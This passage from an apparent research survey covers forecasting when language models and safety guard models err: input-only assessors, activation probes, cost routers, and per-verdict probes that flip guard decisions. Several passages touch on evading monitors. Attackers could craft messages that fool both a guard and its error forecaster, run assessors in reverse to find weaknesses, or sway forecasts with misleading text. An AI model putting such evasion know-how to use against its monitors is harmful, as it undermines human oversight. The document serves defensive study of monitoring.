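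Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo tried this on two collections of tests. One had 4,285 questions and results from 30 models from various companies. The other had 37,529 reasoning questions and results from 14 OpenAI models. In the second collection, the assessor learned from older models and forecast the performance of GPT-4. Forecasts stopped improving at about 100 reference questions, and choosing these questions at random worked about as well as more elaborate methods. When the new questions came from the same mixture as the old ones, the generic assessor was only slightly worse than one built for the new model.

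Forecasts were much worse when the researchers held out a whole type of question, such as arithmetic or causal reasoning. On some of these tests even the model-specific assessors did poorly, and a few of the forecasters had an AUROC below 0.4, which is worse than guessing. The researchers suggest that the features may be inadequate, or that the models may be hard to predict on unfamiliar types of question.

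The method would suit a company that updates its monitor every few months, but if the monitor is usually right, testing it on 100 random messages would reveal little. A monitor that is wrong 1% of the time has a 37% chance of making no errors on them, and two versions with different weaknesses could produce identical lists of results. The reference set would therefore have to consist mostly of messages that earlier versions had misjudged.

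### Rating what an input demands

Embeddings describe what a text is about, which may have little to do with how difficult it is. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) replaced them with ratings of difficulty. They wrote 18 scales for the demands of a question, including logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences, understanding other people's minds, and the amount of work involved. Level 0 means no demand of that kind, and the top level is "5 or above". GPT-4o rated each question on every scale, following the scale's instructions and reasoning step by step. Its ratings agreed well with those of a panel of human annotators.

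The researchers used 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, with the results of 15 language models. For each model they trained three assessors. The first two were random forests, one using the 18 ratings and a nineteenth number for how hard the answer is to guess, and the other using the average embedding of the words in the question. The third was the language model LLaMA-3.1-8B, which they fine-tuned to predict success from the full text. The table gives averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

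| Test questions | Measure | Rated demands | Embeddings | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same mixture as in training | AUROC | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| | ECE | 0.011 | 0.032 | 0.043 |
| Tasks absent from training | AUROC | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| | ECE | 0.022 | 0.047 | 0.075 |
| Benchmarks absent from training | AUROC | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |
| | ECE | 0.037 | 0.114 | 0.121 |

On familiar kinds of question, the fine-tuned model ranked successes and failures as well as the ratings did, though its probabilities were less accurate. The differences grew on unfamiliar benchmarks. The embedding assessor did worse than chance on average, with an AUROC of 0.398 for GPT-4o. It had apparently learned which benchmarks were easy, and that was useless or misleading on a new one. Rated demands transferred better because a question that needs difficult logic can come from any benchmark.

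Even the ratings became less informative for the strongest models. For OpenAI's o1, the AUROC fell from 0.853 on the familiar mixture to 0.710 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline partly to a shortage of very hard questions, since an assessor has few failures to learn from when the model rarely fails. A safety monitor's errors are hard to predict for the same reason when they are rare.

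The random forest trains in four seconds on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the fine-tuned model. But rating each new input requires a long answer from GPT-4o for every scale, which would cost far more than running a typical guard model. The full method could save money only if the monitor were a large reasoning model or the alternative were a human reviewer. The researchers report that six of the scales predict almost as well as the full set, which would cut the cost by about two thirds.

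None of the 18 scales measures harm, so a version for safety monitors would need new ones, perhaps for how much a verdict depends on the speaker's intention or how well the message disguises its subject. The rating model could also refuse to rate some messages. Zhou and colleagues dropped 0.9% of their questions because GPT-4o returned no usable rating, in some cases because OpenAI's moderation filters had blocked the question. That share would presumably be much larger for jailbreaks and weapons requests.

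### Scoring a model together with its assessor

*PredictaBoard* scores a language model together with an assessor that forecasts its success on each question, because a model that fails every question is perfectly predictable but useless. It ranks the questions by the assessor's forecast and measures coverage at a fixed selective risk, which is the largest share of questions the model can answer while its error rate stays below a chosen limit. In one illustration, a system with 50% accuracy beats one with 66% accuracy because the less accurate system's assessor can pick out the questions it will get right.

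Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues paired 41 language models with assessors, which predict from the question alone whether a model will answer correctly. Each assessor combined one of four ways of turning text into numbers with one of three simple classifiers, which gave 492 pairs. They trained the assessors on one part of MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions, and tested them on another. Most assessors performed close to chance, and only a few had an AUROC near 0.7. With an error limit of 20%, the best pairs could still answer a good share of the questions, partly because the best model was right 75% of the time without any assessor. That share dropped sharply at a limit of 10% and was close to zero for every pair at limits stricter than 5%.

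The researchers also applied the same assessors to BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks not used in training. Coverage was even lower. The best pairs on BIG-Bench Hard were not the best pairs on MMLU-Pro, so an operator who chose an assessor by its performance on familiar questions could easily have picked the wrong one.

These results look much worse than the AUROC of 0.84 in *General Scales*, probably partly because the test questions there are more varied. *General Scales* mixes 63 tasks, from reading comprehension to designing molecules, and an assessor can improve its predictions a lot by recognizing the task. MMLU-Pro has a single format and a narrower range of difficulty, so the assessor has to find differences between similar questions. An operator who wants to know which of a million ordinary chat messages a monitor will misjudge may be in a situation closer to MMLU-Pro.

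### Input checks in machine vision

Engineers who use neural networks to interpret camera images face a similar question, and some of their methods need only the input. *PredictaBoard* gives the example of a driving system that always detects pedestrians by day but often fails at night. Its designers could record its error rate under each combination of light and weather, then look up the rate for the current conditions before trusting it. This forecast is crude because it assigns the same risk to every image taken in the same conditions, but the system can use it to determine when to hand control to a human driver.

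In this field, a "monitor" is a check on the vision model, so it serves as a forecaster. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, divide these checks into three types and apply them to a system that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft.

An input-range check tests whether the system is operating under the conditions its designers intended. It can use an aircraft's position and speed, the weather, or image properties such as brightness and contrast. Engineers set the limits in advance, and the check needs no record of the model's errors.

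A novelty check compares the input with the model's training data. One method uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. An autoencoder trained on ordinary images rebuilds strange ones badly, so a large difference between the original and the copy suggests that the input is novel. This check can be done before the vision model runs. Other novelty checks use the vision model's internal features or output, so they can only make a forecast during or after the run.

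Model-based checks use a particular model's internal states or outputs to detect inputs on which that model will fail, whether or not those inputs are unusual. Dario and colleagues separate them from novelty checks because novelty is only a rough guide to error. A model can handle an unfamiliar image correctly and fail on one that looks just like its training data. An assessor also aims to predict a particular model's failures, but it uses only the input.

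Range and novelty checks are easy to adapt to text. For a range check, an operator could trust a monitor only on messages below a certain length and in languages it was built for, and send everything else to a stronger monitor. A novelty check could measure how far a message's embedding lies from those of the monitor's training examples. Neither check would catch an ordinary English sentence that the monitor misclassifies. Novelty is also a fairly weak warning sign for text, because a new slang term is as unfamiliar as a new attack and far more common.

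### What a text reveals about a guard model's errors

A brief literature search found no study that forecasts a guard model's errors from the text alone, before any part of the guard has run. Faulkner and colleagues came closest, but they did not test their forecasters without the guard's verdict. Sandoval and Topcu included a text-only control in their experiments. However, guard models fail more often on some recognizable kinds of message than on others, which is indirect evidence that the text contains some of the information needed for a forecast.

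One such feature is the input's subject. *ExpGuard* (2026) tests guard models on specialized questions about finance, medicine and law. The first two columns of figures below show the error rates of one of these models, Aegis-Guard-D, on users' prompts. The last two are calculated from these rates, first for a test set in which half of the messages are harmful and then for traffic in which 1% are.

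| Subject | Misses | False alarms | All errors, half harmful | All errors, 1% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 18.2% | 6.7% | 12.5% | 6.8% |
| Medicine | 32.1% | 3.2% | 17.7% | 3.5% |
| Law | 15.3% | 10.3% | 12.8% | 10.4% |

The guard misses twice as many harmful prompts in medicine as in law, but it raises the fewest false alarms in medicine. It is therefore least reliable in medicine on a balanced test set but most reliable there in ordinary traffic, where nearly all errors are false alarms. An assessor trained on the balanced set would choose the wrong messages for the reviewer to check.

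The general formula is

P(error | x) = h × m + (1 − h) × a,

where h is the chance that an input like x is harmful, m is the miss rate on such inputs and a is the false-alarm rate. A post-run forecaster can partly avoid the problem, because the verdict shows which error is possible. A pre-run forecaster does better to estimate m and a separately and combine them with the h of the operator's own traffic. An operator who cares mainly about misses would use h × m alone. For an individual message, though, h is just what the monitor is supposed to find out.

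Particular words in an input can also help predict a guard's errors. Lek and colleagues ran several guards on NotInject, a set of harmless prompts containing words that often appear in prompt injections. Qwen3Guard, WildGuard and Granite Guardian rated prompts as more suspicious when they contained more of these words, so a word count could predict some of these guards' false alarms. LLaDA-Guard raised no false alarms at any count, so the same feature would be useless for predicting its errors. An assessor trained on one guard could therefore be badly wrong about another.

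Errors also cluster on short messages without context, and length is easy to measure in advance. *GLiGuard* (2026) analyzes the mistakes of another guard model and gives the examples "Like a gun?" and "Her email inbox.", which the guard flagged although they were labeled safe. But many of the apparent errors in the analysis came from ambiguous or doubtful labels, and in some of these cases the guard's verdict was easier to defend than the label. An assessor trained on such a record learns partly to predict the annotators' mistakes. A reviewer might still want to see the ambiguous messages, but sending a correct verdict for review because of a bad label wastes money.

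The studies of language models mostly avoided this problem. Zhou and colleagues discarded more than a quarter of their original questions, mainly because a question or its answer seemed unreliable or two automatic graders did not clearly agree on the result. An operator cannot discard ambiguous live messages, so a comparable assessor for a monitor would probably have lower AUROCs than those in *General Scales*.

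False alarms also make up a larger share of all alarms when errors are rare. In *Reject Before You Run*, GPT-3 failed on 96% of the rejected questions, but it was failing on almost half of all questions. Suppose an assessor did equally well with a monitor that is wrong on 100 of 10,000 messages, flagging 46% of the errors and 1.6% of the correct verdicts. It would flag 46 errors and about 160 correct verdicts, so only 22% of its alarms would be justified. Reviewing the roughly 200 flagged messages would still be useful, since the error rate on the remaining messages would be about 0.55%, down from 1% overall.

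Training such an assessor would be the harder part. Zhou and colleagues had 194,000 training records, a large share of them failures. If 1% of messages are harmful and the monitor misses a fifth of those, 10,000 labelled messages contain 20 misses, far too few to learn what misses have in common. The operator can add harmful examples from public benchmarks, but then the training data no longer resemble the traffic, and the assessors in these studies did worst on unfamiliar sources.

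Hostile users make the forecast even less reliable, because the person who writes the message controls every feature that a pre-run assessor uses, including subject, length and word choice. But unlike the monitor's own confidence, the forecast does not depend on the monitor, so an attack that makes the monitor confidently wrong does not automatically change the forecast. The attacker has to find a message that makes both the monitor and the forecast wrong.

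Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues point out that bad actors could use an assessor's predictions of failure to find a system's weaknesses, though they expect defenders to benefit more. They also suggest that testers could look for weaknesses by running assessors in reverse, to generate inputs with a desired forecast. An attacker with a copy of a monitor's assessor could do the same, and could try millions of messages on it without sending any to the monitor.

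## Forecasts from a model's internal state before it answers

An assessor uses only an input's text. A probe is a small classifier that uses the numbers a model has computed from that text, and it can make its forecast before the model starts to answer. Researchers have studied these forecasts mostly in models that answer trivia, mathematics and programming questions, because a computer can mark the answers.

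### Training a probe

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token by a list of several thousand numbers called an activation. Each layer of the network updates these lists, and a token's activation can draw on all the tokens before it. The activation at the last token of a question can therefore carry information about the whole question, and the model computes the first word of its answer from that activation.

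To train a probe, researchers run the model on questions with known answers and save the activation h at the last token of each one. They then let the model answer and mark the answers right or wrong. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, use a very simple probe. They average the activations of the questions that the model got right, which gives μ_right, and of those it got wrong, which gives μ_wrong. The probe is the direction from one average to the other:

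w = μ_right − μ_wrong

A new question's score is its position along this direction, measured from the midpoint μ between the two averages:

score(h) = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖

If activations had only two numbers, with averages of (3, 1) for right answers and (1, 1) for wrong ones, a new activation of (2.5, 4) would score 0.5. The second number doesn't affect the score because its average is the same in both groups. A positive score means the activation is closer to the average for right answers.

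This score can rank questions, but it is not a probability, so it cannot be used directly in Chow's rule. A logistic probe instead learns weights w that make 1 / (1 + e^(−w·h)) a good estimate of the chance of a right answer. Its training penalizes large weights because a probe with thousands of weights could otherwise memorize a training set of a few hundred questions.

The researchers also have to choose which layer to use. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues set aside 10,000 trivia questions to make this choice. They found that early layers gave poor forecasts and that performance levelled off about halfway through the network. The probe worked fairly well with 160 training questions, and with 2,560 it matched a probe trained on more than 48,000.

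A probe may only be detecting something obvious, such as the length of the question. To check for this, *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) subtracted the part of each activation value that prompt length could predict, and also tested length alone as a predictor. Length predicted whether a program would pass its tests with an AUROC of 0.657, compared with 0.881 for the probe.

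### The origin in P(IK)

These forecasts go back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), which trained models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. The researchers added an output that turns the activation at the last token of a question into a probability. To build the training data, they had the model answer each trivia question 30 times with random sampling. If 20 answers were right, the question appeared in the data 20 times with the label "known" and 10 times with the label "unknown", so the output learned to give a value near two thirds. This method retrained the whole model along with the new output, whereas a probe leaves the model unchanged.

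The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions. After training on trivia alone, it also did well on simple arithmetic (0.928) but poorly on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems (0.624), and on LAMBADA, which asks for the missing last word of a passage (0.606). It gave low probabilities for almost every LAMBADA passage. Training on four kinds of task, including LAMBADA but not GSM8K, raised the AUROC to 0.853 on LAMBADA and 0.752 on GSM8K.

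P(IK) also changed with the information in the prompt. For a question about which state set up a rodeo hall of fame in 2013, it rose from 18% to 78% when the researchers put an encyclopedia article containing the answer before the question. In mathematics problems, hints taken from failed solutions still raised P(IK) somewhat, though less than good hints did. This suggests that the writer of an input can influence such a forecast with misleading text.

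### From trivia to other subjects

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested whether a simple direction in a frozen model would carry over to new subjects. They used six open models from three families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and trained every probe on trivia questions. For comparison, they trained assessors on embeddings of the same questions and asked each model to state its confidence from 0 to 100%. The table gives the AUROC of each method, averaged over the six models.

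| Test questions | Probe | Assessor | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, as in training | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Countries of cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| GSM8K | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The assessor was slightly better on trivia but again transferred badly to other subjects, and the probe was much better on most of them. The probe can use signs of difficulty that the model has already computed. The largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, was an exception in two ways. Its probe beat the assessor even on trivia, and its stated confidence beat the probe on arithmetic, with an AUROC of 0.913 against 0.835.

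All three methods were close to guessing on GSM8K. Training the probe on more trivia questions did not help, so the problem was not simply a lack of data. Probes generally did reasonably well on other questions from the dataset they were trained on, so the failure on GSM8K is mainly a failure to transfer between datasets. The directions learned from the smaller datasets were mostly at right angles to each other, so at least some captured clues specific to one kind of question.

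The trivia direction may partly measure how familiar a name is to the model, and a model can still give a wrong answer about a familiar name. Questions about the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein scored very high, and Mistral 7B answered them correctly. The question about A. A. Milne's birth year also scored high, but the model's answer was ten years off. The lowest scores were for questions that some models answered with "I don't know" without being told that they could.

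### Mathematics, code and routing

Probes do much better on mathematics when they are trained on it. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (*LLMs Encode Their Failures*, 2026) trained logistic probes on mathematics and programming problems. For the small model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the probe averaged an AUROC of 0.84 on mathematics, compared with 0.64 for a classifier that used the words in the problem and 0.61 for one that used only the problem's length. The probes' advantage was often smaller on code. For Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, which solved only 14% of the problems, the probe reached 0.91 and the word classifier 0.86.

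They then used the probes in a router that chose among five options, three of which were low, medium and high reasoning settings of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B. For each problem, the router picks the option i with the highest value of

p_i − λ × c_i,

where p_i is the probe's forecast of success, c_i is the option's average cost scaled to between 0 and 1, and λ sets how much the operator cares about cost. The table shows the results on 5,000 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. The answer to each problem was a majority vote over five attempts.

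| Method | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Medium reasoning for every problem | 91.4% | $11.78 |
| High reasoning for every problem | 92.0% | $40.00 |
| Router, λ = 0.10 | 92.1% | $12.56 |
| Router, λ = 0 | 93.1% | $26.18 |
| Router with perfect forecasts | 95.7% | $6.44 |

The router matched the accuracy of high reasoning at about 70% lower cost. That comparison favors the router, because high reasoning costs more than three times as much as medium reasoning and is only 0.6 percentage points more accurate. Compared with using medium reasoning for every problem, the router costs slightly more and is 0.7 points more accurate. On a 2025 competition with 30 very hard problems, the router matched the best option at about two thirds of the cost. On GSM8K, using one inexpensive model for every problem did as well as the router.

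With perfect forecasts, the same five options would have solved 95.7% of the MATH problems for half the router's cost, so the probes were the bottleneck. (Part of that gap is unreachable, since a perfect forecaster would also have to foresee which attempts succeed by luck.)

Lugoloobi and colleagues also report that probes get worse as a model reasons for longer. From the low to the high reasoning setting, the average AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64, while accuracy on MATH rose from 86.6% to 92.0%. But the AUROC on MATH stayed at about 0.85. Much of the average decline came from a test of 30 problems. The model at the high setting fails only one or two of them, which is too few to measure AUROC reliably. Better evidence comes from nearly 3,000 problems from American school competitions, where accuracy rose from 60% to 84% and the AUROC fell from 0.793 to 0.691.

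A possible reason is that the activations reflect how hard a problem is for people. On the same school problems, probes predicted human difficulty about equally well at all three settings, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.84, while the correlation between forecasts and the model's own success rate fell from 0.58 to 0.40. A model that reasons at length solves many problems that people find hard, so human difficulty predicts its failures less well.

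### Before and after the answer

Ni and colleagues trained both the early and late forecasters for Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems, so testing the forecasters on factual questions also tested transfer. The table lists their calibration errors alongside the AUROCs.

| Questions | AUROC before | AUROC after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.785 | 0.884 | 0.124 | 0.103 |
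| Factual | 0.650 | 0.725 | 0.268 | 0.104 |

On mathematics, waiting for the response mainly improved the ranking and reduced the calibration error only slightly. On factual questions, the early forecaster's probabilities were off by 27 percentage points on average, compared with 10 for the late forecaster. An operator could not safely reuse a threshold set for the early forecast on one kind of question for another kind.

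The early forecast was ready within 44 milliseconds, and the late one took about 1,500 to 5,300 times as long. Ni and colleagues measured these times on eight questions per dataset, run one at a time. When they processed up to 64 responses at once with faster software, a response to a MATH problem took 0.37 seconds on average. The ratio is therefore a poor guide to the difference in computation on a busy server.

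An early forecaster has to give every response to a question the same score, which limits its AUROC even if it knows the model's exact success rate p on every question. Suppose the success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Questions behind right answers then have density 2p, and those behind wrong answers have density 2(1 − p). The chance that a random right answer comes from an easier question than a random wrong answer is

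∫ (from 0 to 1) 2p × (2p − p²) dp = 5/6.

The best possible early forecaster would have an AUROC of about 0.83 in this case. A late forecaster could do better because it can distinguish a successful attempt at a question from a failed one.

The early forecaster also cannot check whether an answer fits the question, because the model has not yet produced one. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, compare this to the difference between recalling a fact and recognizing it. A person may fail to recall a name yet recognize that a suggested name is wrong. They found that the activation just after an answer predicts whether the model will later reject that answer, and does so better than the model's stated confidence or the probabilities of the answer's words.

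A forecast made soon after a model starts to reason already has some of the benefit of waiting. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a probe on the activation after the first reasoning step had an AUROC of 0.787, which was 98% of the figure for the full reasoning. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports 0.758 after 48 tokens, compared with 0.641 for a simple classifier that used the same text. That test contained only 45 wrong answers. A language model fine-tuned to read the text did better than the simple classifier, so an operator with access only to the text might get a similar early warning.

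### What a monitor could save

These probe studies used models that answer questions, so applying their findings to safety monitors is an inference. *AdaGuard* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measured how much text several guard models write and how long they take on the same hardware. The last column gives each guard's average F1 score.

| Guard | Tokens written | Time per input | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
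| ShieldGemma 9B | 1 | 1.3 s | 55.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 3.4 | 0.8 s | 74.6 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B, low reasoning | 199 | 8.1 s | 90.5 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B, medium reasoning | 570 | 22.1 s | 90.0 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B, high reasoning | 1,600 | 63.0 s | 82.0 |

If a guard answers with one token, as ShieldGemma does, a probe on its final layer saves almost no computation, because only one small calculation remains between the last token's activation and the verdict. A probe halfway through the network could in principle save up to half of the computation, but only on inputs that the operator then sends elsewhere, since the guard still has to finish running on the rest.

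The same limit applies to a guard that reasons. Let r be the cost of reading an input, g the cost of writing the reasoning and the verdict, and q the share of inputs that the forecast sends straight to a stronger monitor or a person. The share of the guard's cost saved is

q × g / (r + g).

If reading takes one second, reasoning takes seven and the forecast diverts 10% of the inputs, the operator saves about 9% of the guard's running time. With 62 seconds of reasoning, the saving is still just under 10%, although the forecast for each diverted input now comes about a minute before the guard would have finished. To save more, the operator has to skip the reasoning on inputs where the guard is likely to be right, and then the early state has to supply the verdict on those inputs as well as the forecast.

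Forecasting from internal state before the answer may be possible for some guards. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, trained guards on the same data with and without written reasoning. With a small Llama model as the base, both versions had an F1 score of 81.4. In an existing reasoning guard, a probe's estimate of harm was about 0.67 both early in the reasoning and at the verdict. When Na had the guard write new reasoning for the same inputs, the majority verdict changed on only about 5% of them. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports 2.5% for another guard on text, though the paper's reasoning guard kept an advantage on images.

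Reading a verdict early is different from forecasting whether it is right, because an early verdict can be just as wrong as a late one. These results still bear on forecasting, because the limit of 5/6 does not apply to a guard that nearly always reaches the same verdict on the same input. They also suggest that using a guard that does not reason would be a simpler way to save money. But Na tested small guards on standard benchmarks, where the decision may be easier than under a long or unusual policy.

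A compromise is to have the model reason only where it might help. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, tested this with a model that predicts world events. They made it answer before reasoning and skipped the reasoning where its early answers agreed, which cut the generated text by 30 to 47% without a loss of accuracy. AdaGuard, a safety monitor, similarly labels each combination of an input and a policy as easy or hard and reasons only about the hard ones. It took 7.5 seconds per input and had an average F1 of 90.3, compared with 11.6 seconds and 89.7 when it always reasoned, and 2.6 seconds and 89.3 when it never did.

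Difficulty is an imperfect predictor of error. Kazemi Rad and colleagues based their difficulty labels on how often repeated verdicts from three models agreed, so an input on which all three made the same mistake would count as easy. Late in training, when AdaGuard chose to reason, the reasoning corrected a wrong verdict in about 23% of cases and made a correct verdict wrong in about 17%. An operator would ideally want a forecast of whether reasoning will help or harm on a given input.

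Predicting a monitor's errors with a linear probe is also difficult because the monitor has only two possible verdicts. Its activations may lie roughly along a line from clearly safe to clearly harmful, with many of the errors near the middle. A linear score changes steadily along that line, so it cannot be high in the middle and low at both ends. One remedy is to train separate probes for inputs the monitor is about to call safe and inputs it is about to call harmful.

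Like an assessor, each of those probes needs examples of the monitor's errors, which are scarce when the monitor is usually right. If a useful probe needs 160 examples, half of them errors, an operator whose monitor is wrong on 1% of messages would have to label about 8,000 messages to find 80 errors.

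## Estimating when a safety classifier's verdict is wrong

Once a monitor gives its verdict, the operator knows which kind of error is possible and can use a forecaster trained for that kind alone. All the forecasts for safety monitors in this section are post-run, so the operator can't use them to avoid running the monitor. They can still help decide which verdicts a person should review and which the system should reverse. The evidence here is more direct than for earlier forecasts, because researchers have trained these forecasters on the recorded errors of guard models and content moderators.

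### One probe for each verdict

Sandoval and Topcu call their method Regime-Conditional Verification, where a "regime" is the set of inputs that received the same verdict. The method leaves the guard model unchanged and adds two small probes, one for safe verdicts and one for unsafe verdicts.

A verdict counts as wrong if it conflicts with the operator's written policy. In the experiments, the language model GPT-5-Nano labeled every item according to the policy, and these labels served as the ground truth. They matched the human annotators' labels on 92% of the items in one dataset and 93% in the other.

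For each item, which is a user's prompt with a chatbot's response, the researchers ran the guard and saved its verdict v and its internal state z at the point of decision. This state is a list of 4,096 or 5,120 numbers, depending on the guard. They sorted the items by verdict and trained a logistic probe on each group to predict errors. On a separate set of items, they then fitted two more numbers per verdict, α and β, to turn the probe's score into a calibrated probability:

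s = w_v · z + b_v

P(verdict is wrong) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(α_v × s + β_v)))

If this probability is above one half, the system flips the verdict.

The tests covered three guards (Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and Beaver) on two datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF (16,422 items) and WildGuardMix (11,708 items). Each run used 45% of the items to train the probes, 35% to calibrate them and 20% to test them, with all responses to the same prompt in the same split. Llama Guard 3 was wrong on 13.6% of the PKU-SafeRLHF items, so its probes had about 1,000 errors to train on.

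### Why a shared probe does worse

Signs of harm in an item make a safe verdict more likely to be wrong and an unsafe verdict less likely to be wrong. A linear probe has one weight for each number in the internal state, so a single probe must use the same weights for both verdicts, even where different weights would predict errors better. Giving it the verdict as an extra input would only raise or lower all the scores for that verdict by the same amount. Calibrating the probe's score separately for each verdict can stretch, shift or reverse it, but cannot change how much one feature counts relative to another.

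Sandoval and Topcu tested these options separately. After corrections from a shared probe with shared calibration, Beaver's agreement with the policy on PKU-SafeRLHF was 86.7%. Agreement was 88.9% when only the calibration was separate, and 92.0% with two separate probes. With separate probes, separating the calibration too made almost no difference on any guard or dataset. Separating both beat sharing both in all 60 paired comparisons, though often by only about one percentage point.

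Training a separate forecaster for each verdict also helped small neural networks and collections of decision trees rank errors better on PKU-SafeRLHF, even though these more flexible models can in principle learn that a feature has opposite meanings for the two verdicts. For Beaver, the separate linear probes had an AUROC of 0.961, compared with 0.913 for decision trees trained on both verdicts together.

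### What the corrections changed

The forecasts ranked errors well for all three guards, with AUROCs of 0.936 to 0.961. The table shows the results when the system flipped every verdict that the forecast rated more likely wrong than right. "Misses caught" is the share of harmful items the guard passed that the system then blocked.

| Guard | Dataset | Agreement with policy | Misses caught | False alarms |
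|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | PKU-SafeRLHF | 86.4% → 92.6% | 70% | 4.9% → 8.0% |
| WildGuard | PKU-SafeRLHF | 90.6% → 93.2% | 38% | 12.0% → 6.7% |
| Beaver | PKU-SafeRLHF | 78.7% → 92.0% | 81% | 1.8% → 8.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | WildGuardMix | 92.3% → 94.3% | 35% | 4.1% → 2.6% |
| WildGuard | WildGuardMix | 93.2% → 94.5% | 29% | 3.8% → 2.6% |
| Beaver | WildGuardMix | 89.8% → 93.3% | 55% | 0.5% → 2.8% |

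Agreement rose in every case, so these forecasters were good enough for flipping, which the chest X-ray forecasters often were not. False alarms rose by up to 7.0 percentage points in three cases and fell by up to 5.3 points in the other three.

The share of misses caught somewhat overstates the benefit of the corrections, because it does not subtract the new misses created when the system flips a correct unsafe verdict. For WildGuard on PKU-SafeRLHF, the system caught 38% of the original misses. If half of the items there are harmful, WildGuard's agreement and false-alarm rates imply that the system created about as many new misses as it caught, so the whole improvement came from fewer false alarms.

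These forecasts also depend on how common harmful content is. Suppose that half of the training items are harmful and a probe estimates a 90% chance that a safe verdict is a miss. In traffic where 1% of messages are harmful, the odds of a miss are 99 times lower, so the same internal state implies a chance of about 8%. An operator who kept the original calibration would wrongly block many harmless messages. After recalibrating, the operator would accept the verdict or, if a miss would be harmful enough, ask a reviewer to check it.

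### Mistakes and differences of policy

Some of the errors in this study occurred because the operator's policy differed from the one the guard had learned. The operator's policy treats a chatbot's agreement to help with a harmful request as a violation, even if the response contains nothing harmful. Llama Guard 3 and Beaver had not been trained on this rule. On PKU-SafeRLHF, both guards' detection rates were about 12 percentage points lower for these violations than for the kinds they had been trained to catch. The corrections brought each guard's detection rate for these violations to within 1.8 points of the rate it had reached on the familiar kinds. A guard that consistently applies a different rule is probably easier to predict than one that makes occasional mistakes under the same rule.

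The researchers also scored the corrected verdicts against the datasets' human labels, which they had not used for training. Agreement rose in four of the six cases, including from 81.3% to 91.6% for Beaver on PKU-SafeRLHF. It fell in the other two, both on WildGuardMix. Llama Guard 3's agreement fell slightly, while WildGuard, which had been trained on part of that dataset, fell from 98.7% to 95.7%, more than tripling its error rate against the human labels. The probes had moved WildGuard's verdicts towards GPT-5-Nano's judgments under the policy, which differ from the human labels on 7% of those items.

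An older method shows how much a forecaster can gain when it learns from the same labels as the classifier. Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, attached a second network, ConfidNet, to an image classifier that had finished training. ConfidNet reads the classifier's internal features and predicts the probability that the classifier gives to the true class. During training the true class is known, so this probability is available as a target. If it is above 1/2, the classifier must be right, and with K classes it must be wrong if the probability is below 1/K. (With two classes, the two limits meet and the target separates right from wrong completely.)

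The gains over the classifier's ordinary confidence were small, with AUROC rising from 0.915 to 0.921 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.857 to 0.863 on CIFAR-100. Part of the difficulty was that the classifiers made few mistakes on their training images, which left ConfidNet few errors to learn from. Setting aside a tenth of the images to train ConfidNet did not help on most datasets, because such a small set also contained few errors.

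*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) later compared ConfidNet and other methods on more datasets and under realistic distribution shifts. None beat the classifier's plain confidence across all the datasets and shifts. ConfidNet did worse than plain confidence on wildlife photographs (an AURC of 0.143 against 0.062) but better on images of tissue samples (0.005 against 0.010).

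The probes on guard models may have gained more because GPT-5-Nano's labels contained information the guards had never learned. A guard's verdict and a perfect forecast of its errors together give the true label, so two good probes amount to a new harm classifier built on the guard's internal features. A useful baseline would be a single probe trained to predict harm directly from the same features. If it did as well, forecasting errors would have no advantage over retraining the last step of the guard.

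### Misses behind confident verdicts

Only operators who run the guard on their own computers can access its internal state, so Sandoval and Topcu tested forecasters that used only the guard's score, again with one for each verdict. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the share of misses caught fell from 70% to 22% for Llama Guard 3 and from 38% to 6% for WildGuard. On WildGuardMix, it fell from 35% to 10% for Llama Guard 3 and from 29% to 3% for WildGuard.

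Much of this loss does not show up in overall agreement. Agreement with scores alone was at most 5.1 percentage points lower than with internal states, but the uncorrected guards were often almost as close to the internal-state level. For Llama Guard 3 on PKU-SafeRLHF, the corrections raised agreement from 86.4% to 87.6% with scores and to 92.6% with internal states. For WildGuard on the same data, corrections based on scores slightly lowered agreement.

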